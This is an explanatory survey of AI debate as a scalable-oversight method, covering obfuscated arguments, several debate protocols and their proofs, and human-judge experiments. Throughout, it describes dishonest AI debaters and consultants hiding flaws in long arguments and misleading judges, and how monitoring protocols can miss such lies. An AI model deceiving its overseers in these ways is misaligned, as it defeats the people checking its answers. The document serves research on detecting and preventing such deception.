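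The debater looks for a relevant sub-claim that an honest person might make. It should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many such choices, the debater either happens to be defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct a long argument whose flaw nobody could locate for every physics question they had been studying, including puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. This suggests that the problem extends beyond formal logic. The evidence is limited, because they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

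### Proving that a number has factors without finding them

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whether a large number is prime as an example. A computer can quickly show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of those factors.

For example, it's possible to prove that 91 isn't prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. If an odd number p is prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, but 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their example, builds on the same idea and works quickly on enormous numbers. Factoring them is much harder, and no publicly known method does it in polynomial time on a non-quantum computer.

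Suppose that x is the product of two secret primes, each 1,024 binary digits long, and that Alice falsely claims x is prime.

1. Alice divides the range of possible factors into two halves and says that neither contains a factor of x.
2. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and becomes confident that x is composite. At least one of Alice's two claims must therefore be false.
3. Bob has to choose a half to challenge. He can't work out which one contains the factor, so he guesses.
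4. Alice splits that half in two and makes the same claim about each part, and Bob guesses again.
5. Eventually a single number is left. The judge divides x by it, finds a remainder, and Alice wins.

If x is composite, one of its factors is no larger than its square root, so Alice needs to cover only about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. The debate lasts about 1,024 rounds, and Bob's chance of ending at the factor is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. Alice can follow her strategy with almost no computation and without knowing the factors, but Bob would have to factor x to reply reliably.

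The earlier debate about counting primes had nearly the same structure, but there Bob had unlimited computing power and knew which half was wrong.

Factoring is only assumed to be hard, and someone could prove that assumption wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the details. Ten days earlier, neither company was publicly confirmed to have a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, according to The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026). A fast factoring method would invalidate this example, but a liar could use any other search that is too hard for both debaters.

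### Why "there must be an error somewhere" can't simply win

Bob could truthfully tell the judge, "x is composite, so one of these claims is wrong, but I don't know which." It seems unfair for him to lose after saying this. Barnes and Christiano explain the difficulty using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite.

The honest debater says that a primality test shows the number to be composite. It supports the test with a two-step proof, first that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater replies that one of those two claims must be wrong, but the dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the two steps in the proof must be wrong.

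Breaking the arguments into smaller steps doesn't remove the symmetry, because the judge always arrives at a step that one debater calls correct and the other calls very likely but not certain. Every such step is correct in the honest argument and almost every one is correct in the dishonest argument, so a judge who checks a few will usually see no difference.

If the judge rejects arguments on a general suspicion that they are flawed, a liar can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. But a judge who ignores general suspicions will accept false arguments that are obfuscated.

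A judge could do better by asking whether the opponent would have found an error if there were one. This probably works in the number example, because the honest debater can explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If an opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that the proof is sound, but failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that the number is prime. Barnes and Christiano accept this reply and don't expect their number example to defeat debate in practice.

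They found no similar way to recognise the obfuscated physics arguments. Length doesn't distinguish them, because honest arguments are long too. Two honest arguments that they wrote out for comparison each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge also can't reject an argument just because it differs from the debater's real reasons, since honest experts often rely on intuition and have to construct a separate argument that a layperson can follow. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an approach is suspicious, but can't easily turn that experience into steps for the judge to check.

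The judge also had to assess the honest arguments very precisely. The widest disagreement over any final step was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

### How rarely a guess finds the false step

If an argument has n steps and one is false, a critic who picks a step at random finds the false one with probability 1/n. Checking k different steps raises this to k/n. In an argument of 1,000 steps, checking one step finds the false step 0.1% of the time, and checking 100 finds it 10% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires checking 950 steps, nearly the whole argument.

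If a liar is caught only once in 1,000 debates, judges' mistakes can make the effect on its reward too small for training to discourage the lie. Suppose the judge examines one step per debate and gets 1% of those steps wrong. An honest debater then loses 1% of its debates, and the liar loses about 1.1%. A heavier penalty for losing wouldn't help much, because the honest debater would incur it almost as often.

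A debate that keeps halving the question can miss every error in a false answer, even when there are several. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who know the total count for a huge range but can only estimate the counts for its parts until those parts are small enough to count exactly. A liar could add 16 to the true total and split the excess evenly between the halves each time. The excess in each half is then too small to distinguish from uncertainty in the estimates, so the critic has to guess. If the estimates are good and it takes 20 halvings to reach a part the debaters can count, the chance that this part contains one of the 16 errors is about 1 in 65,000.

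Random checks work much better when a false conclusion needs many false steps. Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support the claim. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of finding a wrongly counted paper with one random check, and about a 94% chance with ten. But if Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

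### Which knowledge debate can still reach

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning step by step from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. Debate mainly checks the first kind. A model that recognises something because it has seen millions of examples may have no chain of reasons to defend. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed adding imitative generalization to debate. This technique looks for background knowledge that people can understand and that helps them predict the data.

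Obfuscated arguments also make some step-by-step knowledge hard to check. Debate can still handle an argument that is short enough for the debaters to search completely, or one that stays sound unless many of its steps are false. It works less well when a model reaches a correct answer quickly through its own concepts, but the only argument a person could follow is long, fragile and unlike the model's reasoning. The model might be unable to find an error in that argument. Even if it could find any error that existed, it might have no way to convince the judge that finding none is evidence that the argument is sound.

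Barnes and Christiano expect this problem to matter for many important decisions. Experts can justifiably be 90% confident in their answers to far more questions than they can settle with a written argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

The 2018 proof suggested that debate could answer every question in PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real models to meet that assumption, but they hoped that models with clever ways of representing a problem could show the judge that an enormous argument was trustworthy by guiding the judge through small parts of it.

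By the end of 2020, they thought this hope was too optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for questions in MA, the class of questions whose answers have proofs short enough for a polynomial-time checker to verify with the help of random choices. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large to read unaided, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. And if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could simply write out their full arguments and have a model trained to imitate human judges look for errors.

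Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot the flaws, as later protocols try to do, or they could find reasons to trust what models learn from data without checking each answer through debate.

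## Protocols designed against untraceable flaws

Obfuscated arguments succeed because a dishonest debater can easily split a claim into parts, while the honest debater may have no feasible way to find the false part. Since 2023, theorists have designed three debate protocols that remove this advantage. Each does so by rejecting some true arguments, so its value depends on which true arguments it rejects.

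All three treat human judgement as a black box, meaning the debaters and the judge can get a person's answer to a question but can't inspect how the person reached it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about checking a single untrusted prover become false when the computation includes a black box. It restores efficient checking by adding a second prover with the opposite aim.

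### Doubly-efficient debate

Unlike the 2018 proof, doubly-efficient debate requires the honest side to be able to win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than either debater.

The debate starts from a question and a list of instructions for answering it. Some instructions are mechanical, such as adding two numbers, and others need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. For steps that need judgement, the debaters predict what a person would say, and only the judge asks real people. The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. As in the protocol that lets a judge read only a few bits, Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob, who has followed the same instructions, names one that he says is wrong.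 The judge checks only that step, with a person's help if it needs judgement, and Alice wins if the step is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the instructions take T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T. The judge needs only one human judgement, however large T is. If Alice's final result is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find a wrong step by comparing her record with his own.

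Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write out the whole argument. In the factoring example, she would have to record all roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. But an honest debater can't use an argument that is too long to write out either. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this requirement to making a programmer document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

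### When the judge's answers are noisy

People disagree, so the full version treats each human answer as a random draw with a fixed probability. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. She and Bob then each supply a random number without knowing the other's, and the two numbers together determine whether the record says yes or no, so neither debater can control the answer. If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, he stops the debate there. The judge then puts that question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her figure. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step decides the result.

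For example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Alice discards one study and says that 75% of people would agree it is clearly flawed. Bob objects, so the judge asks human raters about only that study.

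Alice could still cheat by shifting many probabilities slightly. If she shifts the probability of each of 1,000 answers by a tenth of a percentage point, no feasible survey will detect any single shift, but together the shifts might reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes a limit K on how much small shifts can add up. If no answer's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K × δ.

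Under that assumption, Alice wins at least 60% of the time if she is right and plays honestly, and at most 40% of the time if she is wrong and Bob plays honestly. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the 60% to 99%. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on T.

That number can still be very large. With the constants in the written proof, the judge would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question even if K were 1. Proofs of this kind often use loose constants, so the theorem is best read as a result about how the number of answers grows. K can also be as large as T, in which case the number grows with T² and checking every step would take less work.

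This undercuts the paper's motivating example, a legal contract in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. If the contract is sound only when all T passages are sound, then K is about T and the noisy version saves no work. The simpler version saves work, but only if people judge every passage consistently.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend both versions to questions that come without instructions. Alice must propose a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out, and Bob can attack any part of this. The guarantee covers any solution that people could verify with enough time and careful thought.

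People judge only during training. When the model is in use, Alice and Bob still debate, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This differs from the 2018 plan, in which a trained model could answer without a debate.

The debaters also have to predict human answers very accurately, which may be too much to expect. The theorem covers random disagreement among people but not errors they share, so if most people misjudge a kind of study in the same way, a debater who predicts their mistake wins.

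### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) goes back to splitting claims into parts, so that Alice doesn't have to write out the whole argument. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and no longer has to name the false one. Alice, the prover, has to show where his probabilities are wrong, which she can't do if neither of them can find the flaw.

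The debaters start with a question and a rule for combining parts, such as "the claim is true if most of its parts are true". They also agree on the number of levels of splitting, d, and on a number ρ (rho) that limits how fragile an argument may be. In the corrected version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. A computer draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
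2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts. He can also say how they are related, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
4. The computer draws a set of true and false parts from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule to see whether the whole claim would be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
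5. Alice picks one part as the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d levels, Alice says once more whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The judge decides whether the last claim is true, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, from a starting reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) to 1/ρ at the last split and 1 at the judge's verdict.

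Step 4 checks whether Bob is consistent. If he gave the whole claim a 90% chance but his figures for the parts imply 60%, Alice can say that 90% is too high and gain 0.3 times the stake on average. If Bob's figures are consistent at every level, he is still subject to the judge's verdict at the end.

### A bug that neither side can find

Suppose Alice submits a program of ten functions and claims it works. Both debaters know from a failed test that one function has a bug, but neither can tell which. If Bob had to name the faulty function, he would guess right one time in ten, and Alice would win the other nine.

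In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives the program a 0% chance of working. He says that exactly one of its ten functions is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the faulty one, so each has a 90% chance of being sound. These figures are consistent, and Alice gains nothing from step 4. She picks a function and says that 90% is too low. The judge finds the function sound nine times in ten, which gains her 0.1, and finds the bug one time in ten, which loses her 0.9, so her average gain is zero.

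Alice could split the chosen function into ten smaller pieces to hide the bug more deeply, but her average gain would still be zero.

| Levels of splitting | Alice's win rate if Bob must name a part | Alice's gain if the last part is sound | Alice's loss if it is faulty | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ten parts | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2, ten parts each | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
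| d, q parts each | 1 − 1/qᵈ | 1/qᵈ | 1 − 1/qᵈ | 0 |

Alice also misses the starting reward, because Bob assigned zero probability to her answer being right. She would have earned it by admitting that the program was broken.

### Probabilities that Alice can't fault

In that example, Bob's probabilities reflected everything either debater knew, but Alice may have hunches that his probabilities don't reflect. If she remembers writing three of the functions in a hurry, and the bug is in one of them, she can pick any other function, say that 90% is too low, and win 0.1 every time. Bob has to learn to rate the hurried functions lower.

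Bob's probabilities must be computationally indistinguishable from the truth, though they don't have to match it. This means that for any test Alice has the computing power to run, the average output on the true answers must differ by less than a small number δ from the average output on answers drawn at random using Bob's probabilities. Alice's choice of a part and a direction is such a test, so she can gain only about 2δ per round on average.

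To prove that Bob can do this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who treats every combination of true and false parts as equally likely. Whenever one of Alice's tests exposes him, they adjust his probabilities to defeat that test. They show that the number of adjustments needed is at most proportional to 2^q/δ². Bob can apply these adjustments by repeatedly running a copy of Alice's strategy, so he needs a limited multiple of her computation.

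That multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each split has very few parts. Nobody can run the procedure that finds the adjustments, because it uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

The proof also assumes that Bob has access to all of Alice's knowledge. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving says this should hold if the debaters are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

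### The stability condition

Bob can also spread doubt over a true argument. Suppose Alice truthfully says that all 20 bolts in a bridge are sound, and ρ is 4. An honest Bob would agree, and Alice would collect the starting reward of 1/16, or about 0.06. But Bob can claim that exactly one bolt is loose and give each bolt a 95% chance of being sound. His figures are consistent, so Alice gains only 0.05 when the judge finds the bolt she picked to be sound, and Bob loses less than he would have by agreeing.

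To prevent this, the protocol requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. The bridge argument is only 20-stable, because Bob can overturn it completely by assigning each bolt a 5% chance of being loose.

An argument that rests on a majority of the evidence can be much more stable. For example, an argument that rests on a two-thirds majority of studies is 4-stable. Overturning that majority requires errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so Bob has to lower each supporting study's probability by 25 percentage points. Alice can pick any of these studies and gain 0.25 from the judge's verdict, so Bob does worse by lying than by agreeing.

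By the main theorem, if Alice knows the truth of every part of her argument and the argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. If she sometimes lies, some Bob with limited extra computation can hold her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Developers could therefore judge from Alice's average reward whether training had worked, if they had also trained Bob well.

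The second half doesn't need stability. An unstable argument for a false answer still gets Alice almost no reward, so when the condition fails, the protocol wrongly rejects true answers rather than accepting false ones.

The judge gives one verdict per debate. With splits into 99 parts, three levels and a ρ of 4, honesty has a noticeable advantage after around 4³ = 64 debates, ignoring constant factors. If Bob had to guess which part was false, he would need about 99³, or 970,000, debates to catch one lie.

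The guarantee about training describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, so Bob needs several training updates for each of hers. To guarantee that Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly with the same ρ and number of levels, the theorem requires stable arguments that Alice fully understands on all but about 1 in 25,600 questions. The guarantee covers only her average accuracy over many questions, so she might lie successfully on some.

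The 2025 version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each part given the parts before it, and the corrected version uses each part's overall probability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Picking the part to check at random

Li and colleagues include those three researchers. Their protocol, published in October 2026, handles the same class of arguments with simpler rules:

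1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into q parts and says whether each is true. She loses if her answers don't imply the claim under the agreed rule.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. Alice loses if the sensitivity is above the limit ρ.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, using weights from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
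5. After d levels, the judge checks Alice's last answer. She wins if it is right.

To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives each part a weight. Any set of parts whose errors would overturn the claim must have a total weight of at least 1. Within that limit, Bob makes the total weight of all the parts as small as he can, and this minimum is the fractional block sensitivity.

| Alice's claim | Weights | Sensitivity |
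|---|---|---|
| All 20 bolts are sound | 1 for each bolt | 20 |
| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and 66 do | 1/17 for each supporting paper | About 3.9 |
| A photograph is genuine and at least two of three laboratory tests are positive (all three are) | 1 for the photograph, 1/2 for each test | 2.5 |

For the claim about the photograph, Bob picks the photograph 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. If the claim is false, either the photograph is fake or at least two tests are negative. Either way, Bob has at least a 40% chance of picking a false part, and 40% is 1 divided by the sensitivity.

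The same reasoning works for any claim. If the claim is false, Alice's wrong answers form a set of errors that would overturn it, so their total weight is at least 1. The total weight of all the parts is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that bound is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once.

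This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. The guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable because Bob no longer needs a response fitted to Alice's particular strategy.

Their theorem assumes that the judge never errs. If the judge got 1% of the final checks wrong, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of those 190 debates, so a single loss wouldn't prove that she lied. Her loss rate over several hundred debates could still show whether she was lying, because she would lose about 1% of debates when honest and at least 2.5% when lying.

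### What "optimal" means here

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with the same arguments. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right with probability 1 − ε must look up at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ judgements, where d is the number of levels. For 95% reliability with a ρ of 4 and three levels, the minimum is 58. The protocol is "instance-optimal" because this minimum applies to each argument, not only the hardest ones.

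The minimum counts both the judgements people give and Bob's predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate can work with a single human judgement without contradicting the theorem because Bob predicts all the others. The table compares the methods for an argument with three levels of 99 parts and a ρ of 4.

| Method | Human judgements | Judgements Bob must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Check every final part | 970,299 | None |
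| Doubly-efficient debate with a consistent judge | 1 | Up to 970,299 |
| Random picking, for a 95% chance of catching a lie | About 190 | None |

The theorem also depends on treating human judgement as a black box. Mathematicians have far more powerful ways to check a computation when they can examine its inner workings. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this with a person, because it would require reading the code behind human judgement. They still hope that a weaker assumption about people would allow better protocols.

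### Whether the checking needs a rival

In the October protocol, Bob doesn't need to know anything about the subject. He calculates weights and picks a part at random, which an ordinary program could do. If Bob knows where the lie is, he can choose that part and win sooner, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that knowledge.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the rival. They object that debate requires two equally able models, at least one with an incentive to be truthful. Their method instead requires a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The single model first sends the judge checksums of its questions and answers, so that it can't easily change them later. The judge then spot-checks a few. In the most efficient version, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, but that version protects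 only against lying models with limited computing power.

Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that a few wrong answers could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest making a fragile computation more robust by asking several people each question and using the majority answer. This helps with scattered mistakes. But if the result for a contract depends on each of 1,000 passages, a majority of wrong answers about one passage can still overturn it, even if those are only about 1 in 2,000 of all the answers.

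They also cite a proof that no single-model method can work for every computation involving a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, a judge working with a single model has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a case with one human judgement, because Bob checks the answers and points to the wrong one. So a knowledgeable rival is most useful when an argument is fragile but short enough for the rival to check in full. For robust arguments, random checks can replace much of what the rival does.

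### Which real arguments qualify

Arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence are the best candidates for the two protocols that limit sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give empirical science and legal arguments as examples. Software could also qualify if Alice supplies enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if no single test is convincing.

Mathematical proofs don't qualify, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. The same goes for a claim that a computer system has no security holes. The protocols could allow such arguments by increasing ρ to match the number of parts in the argument, but they would then save almost no work compared with checking every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for the rest.

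It is unclear how many ordinary questions have stable arguments. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the theory but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from her original work on obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as telling some honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and a judge who rejects both hasn't done that. She also thought her human debaters might have used the wrong tactics, and might have been able to build more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed and added that later experiments on supervising AI had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

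Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, in the sense of stability defined earlier. But they asked whether a human judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI suggested testing debate on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

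None of the three protocols corrects systematic human error. Irving gave the example of people judging AI safety research, who "love to be optimistic" that new safety schemes might work. If the judge shares that optimism, even checking every part would lead to the wrong conclusion.

### The first attempt at training

The papers on doubly-efficient debate and random picking contain no training experiments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by 2026 standards, on questions about long passages. Stronger AI models stood in for the human judge.

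They updated the estimator after every batch of debates, to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts, and updated the prover after every fifth batch. This schedule follows the advice to train Bob more often than Alice. However, they trained the estimator directly on correct labels, whereas the protocol would reward it only with the negative of the prover's score.

Neither model clearly learned. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate, the prover's parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%, even though it could read the passage.

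Guan and Hou conclude that the rewards in the theory don't easily translate into something ordinary training can learn, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't settle whether it is structural, because the smallest prover barely changed from its starting point, and little can be inferred from its results about where a prover that responded to the rewards would end up. They acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts probably contributed, and that the result doesn't refute the theory. They also didn't test the prover on arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

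## What human judges accept after hearing both sides

A critic that finds the flaw and explains it well still loses if the judge won't accept the explanation. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might keep a false belief whatever the critic replies, and that they might not understand what the debaters are arguing about.

### Stubborn beliefs and unfamiliar proofs

Belief bias is a problem when Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. A debate follows a single line of argument, so Bob can't raise every objection. The one he picks may also rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and Alice has no reason to help him defend them.

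Irving and colleagues think that above some level of reliability a judge is good enough for debate, but they didn't know whether people reach it. In case people don't, they suggested five remedies:

1. Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
2. Find out who judges well, and give those people's verdicts more weight.
3. Change the setting or the instructions. People can score higher on science tests, for instance, when the instructions direct them to what is known instead of what they believe.
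4. Find out which questions people judge badly, and don't rely on their verdicts there.
5. Train the judges, or let them improve with practice.

Debaters trained to win would probably also learn to influence the judge's bias. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and do harm otherwise.

To illustrate the second worry, Irving and colleagues return to the proof that runs to thousands of pages. Alice says it is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know most of the words in these passages, so the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it comes down to four statements:

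1. Taking the left adjoint of a forgetful functor gives the free functor from sets to groups.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the fourth. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the fourth follows from the others, and can rule against her. Alice can't avoid that ruling by rejecting one statement after another, because she committed at the start to a location for the first mistake.

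Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they had doubts too. A debater might make a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw, which the opponent might miss. A debate might also run to 100 statements when the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, following three at a time is enough, just as a beginner can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and reading the final score, but in practice such a judge may make more mistakes.

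Later experiments with human judges are mainly relevant to the first worry. The judges answered questions about short stories, a pandemic and recent technology, and none had to assess a long chain of unfamiliar reasoning. The 2019 physics debates at OpenAI came closer, but they produced a list of tactics and few statistics.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Human debaters argued for assigned answers, and judges had 90 seconds with the full passage. In the first experiment, reported in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, each debater had one turn. The second experiment added one round of rebuttal. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

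A year later, Michael and colleagues reported a better result with questions from the same collection in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question had one right and one wrong answer and was about a science fiction story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could lie about what a passage meant but not about its wording.

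The judge could ask questions in every round and decided when to stop. For comparison, the team ran consultancies, in which the lone speaker had twice as much space per turn.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence that debate works better, because a gap that large would come up by chance about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good (p = 0.04). The team also introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

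The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only about 3.5% of the story. Judges earned points for putting a high probability on the right answer and lost a few for each extra round. The average judge in a consultancy would have scored higher by answering "50%" at the start and stopping there.

When a dishonest consultant argued alone, judges accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 16% in debates. Michael and colleagues reviewed all the wrong verdicts, about two dozen in each format, and tagged each with one or more causes.

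| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest debater played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

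So the critic and the judge both failed often. A more skilled honest debater might fix the critic's failures, but the judge's inattention is a separate problem. That inattention also varied a great deal between judges. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck explains some of this, since each judge saw so few debates, but the results give some support to finding good judges and relying on them.

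### Debaters picked for persuasiveness

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, and found that debate made no difference. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 gave the judge less than half as much newly quoted text per round as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

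Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got stronger arguments from AI debaters by using the newer GPT-4-Turbo and having it write 16 candidate arguments for each turn. A second model that couldn't see the story then chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. The questions again came from QuALITY, and software again marked which quotations were genuine. Each debate had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words.

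The team recruited 30 human judges and trained them, then kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their verdicts well. Each received 47 questions about stories they couldn't read. They answered 88% correctly after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, against 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges improved from 48% unaided to 76% with debate, but only to 54% with consultancy.

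Khan and colleagues found that human judges were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they only read a finished transcript. Michael and colleagues had credited their own success to three changes: they let the judge ask questions, let the debate run as long as the judge wanted, and hid the story. Because Khan and colleagues got good results without questions and with a fixed three rounds, the hidden story is the most likely reason for the difference from Parrish's result. Parrish's judges could skim the passage, and the debaters' snippets may have added little to what they had already seen. When the judge can't see the story at all, almost anything a debater reveals is useful.

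Khan and colleagues also measured how judges' accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive, although only with AI judges. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models. The debaters that won most often also gained the most from arguing for the right answer, so judges became more accurate as the debaters got better. With consultants, judges became less accurate, because the better consultants were at winning approval, the more their skill helped wrong answers.

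This is probably the study's most encouraging result for debate, since training would push debaters in this direction. But the human judges saw only the strongest kind of debater, so the study didn't test whether people would follow the same trend. Michael and colleagues' figures fit that trend. When skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, but changes that small could be due to chance.

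The models assigned to argue for wrong answers in Khan's experiment may also have been weaker liars than a deceptive model would be. Their training had encouraged honesty, and they often conceded when defending a wrong answer. The team reduced these concessions by choosing the most plausible wrong answer for each question. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work on a model inclined to deceive.

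### What the verified quotations do

Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a plot that supports the wrong answer. The honest debater could only contradict it, and a judge who can't see the story would have no way to tell which account was true.

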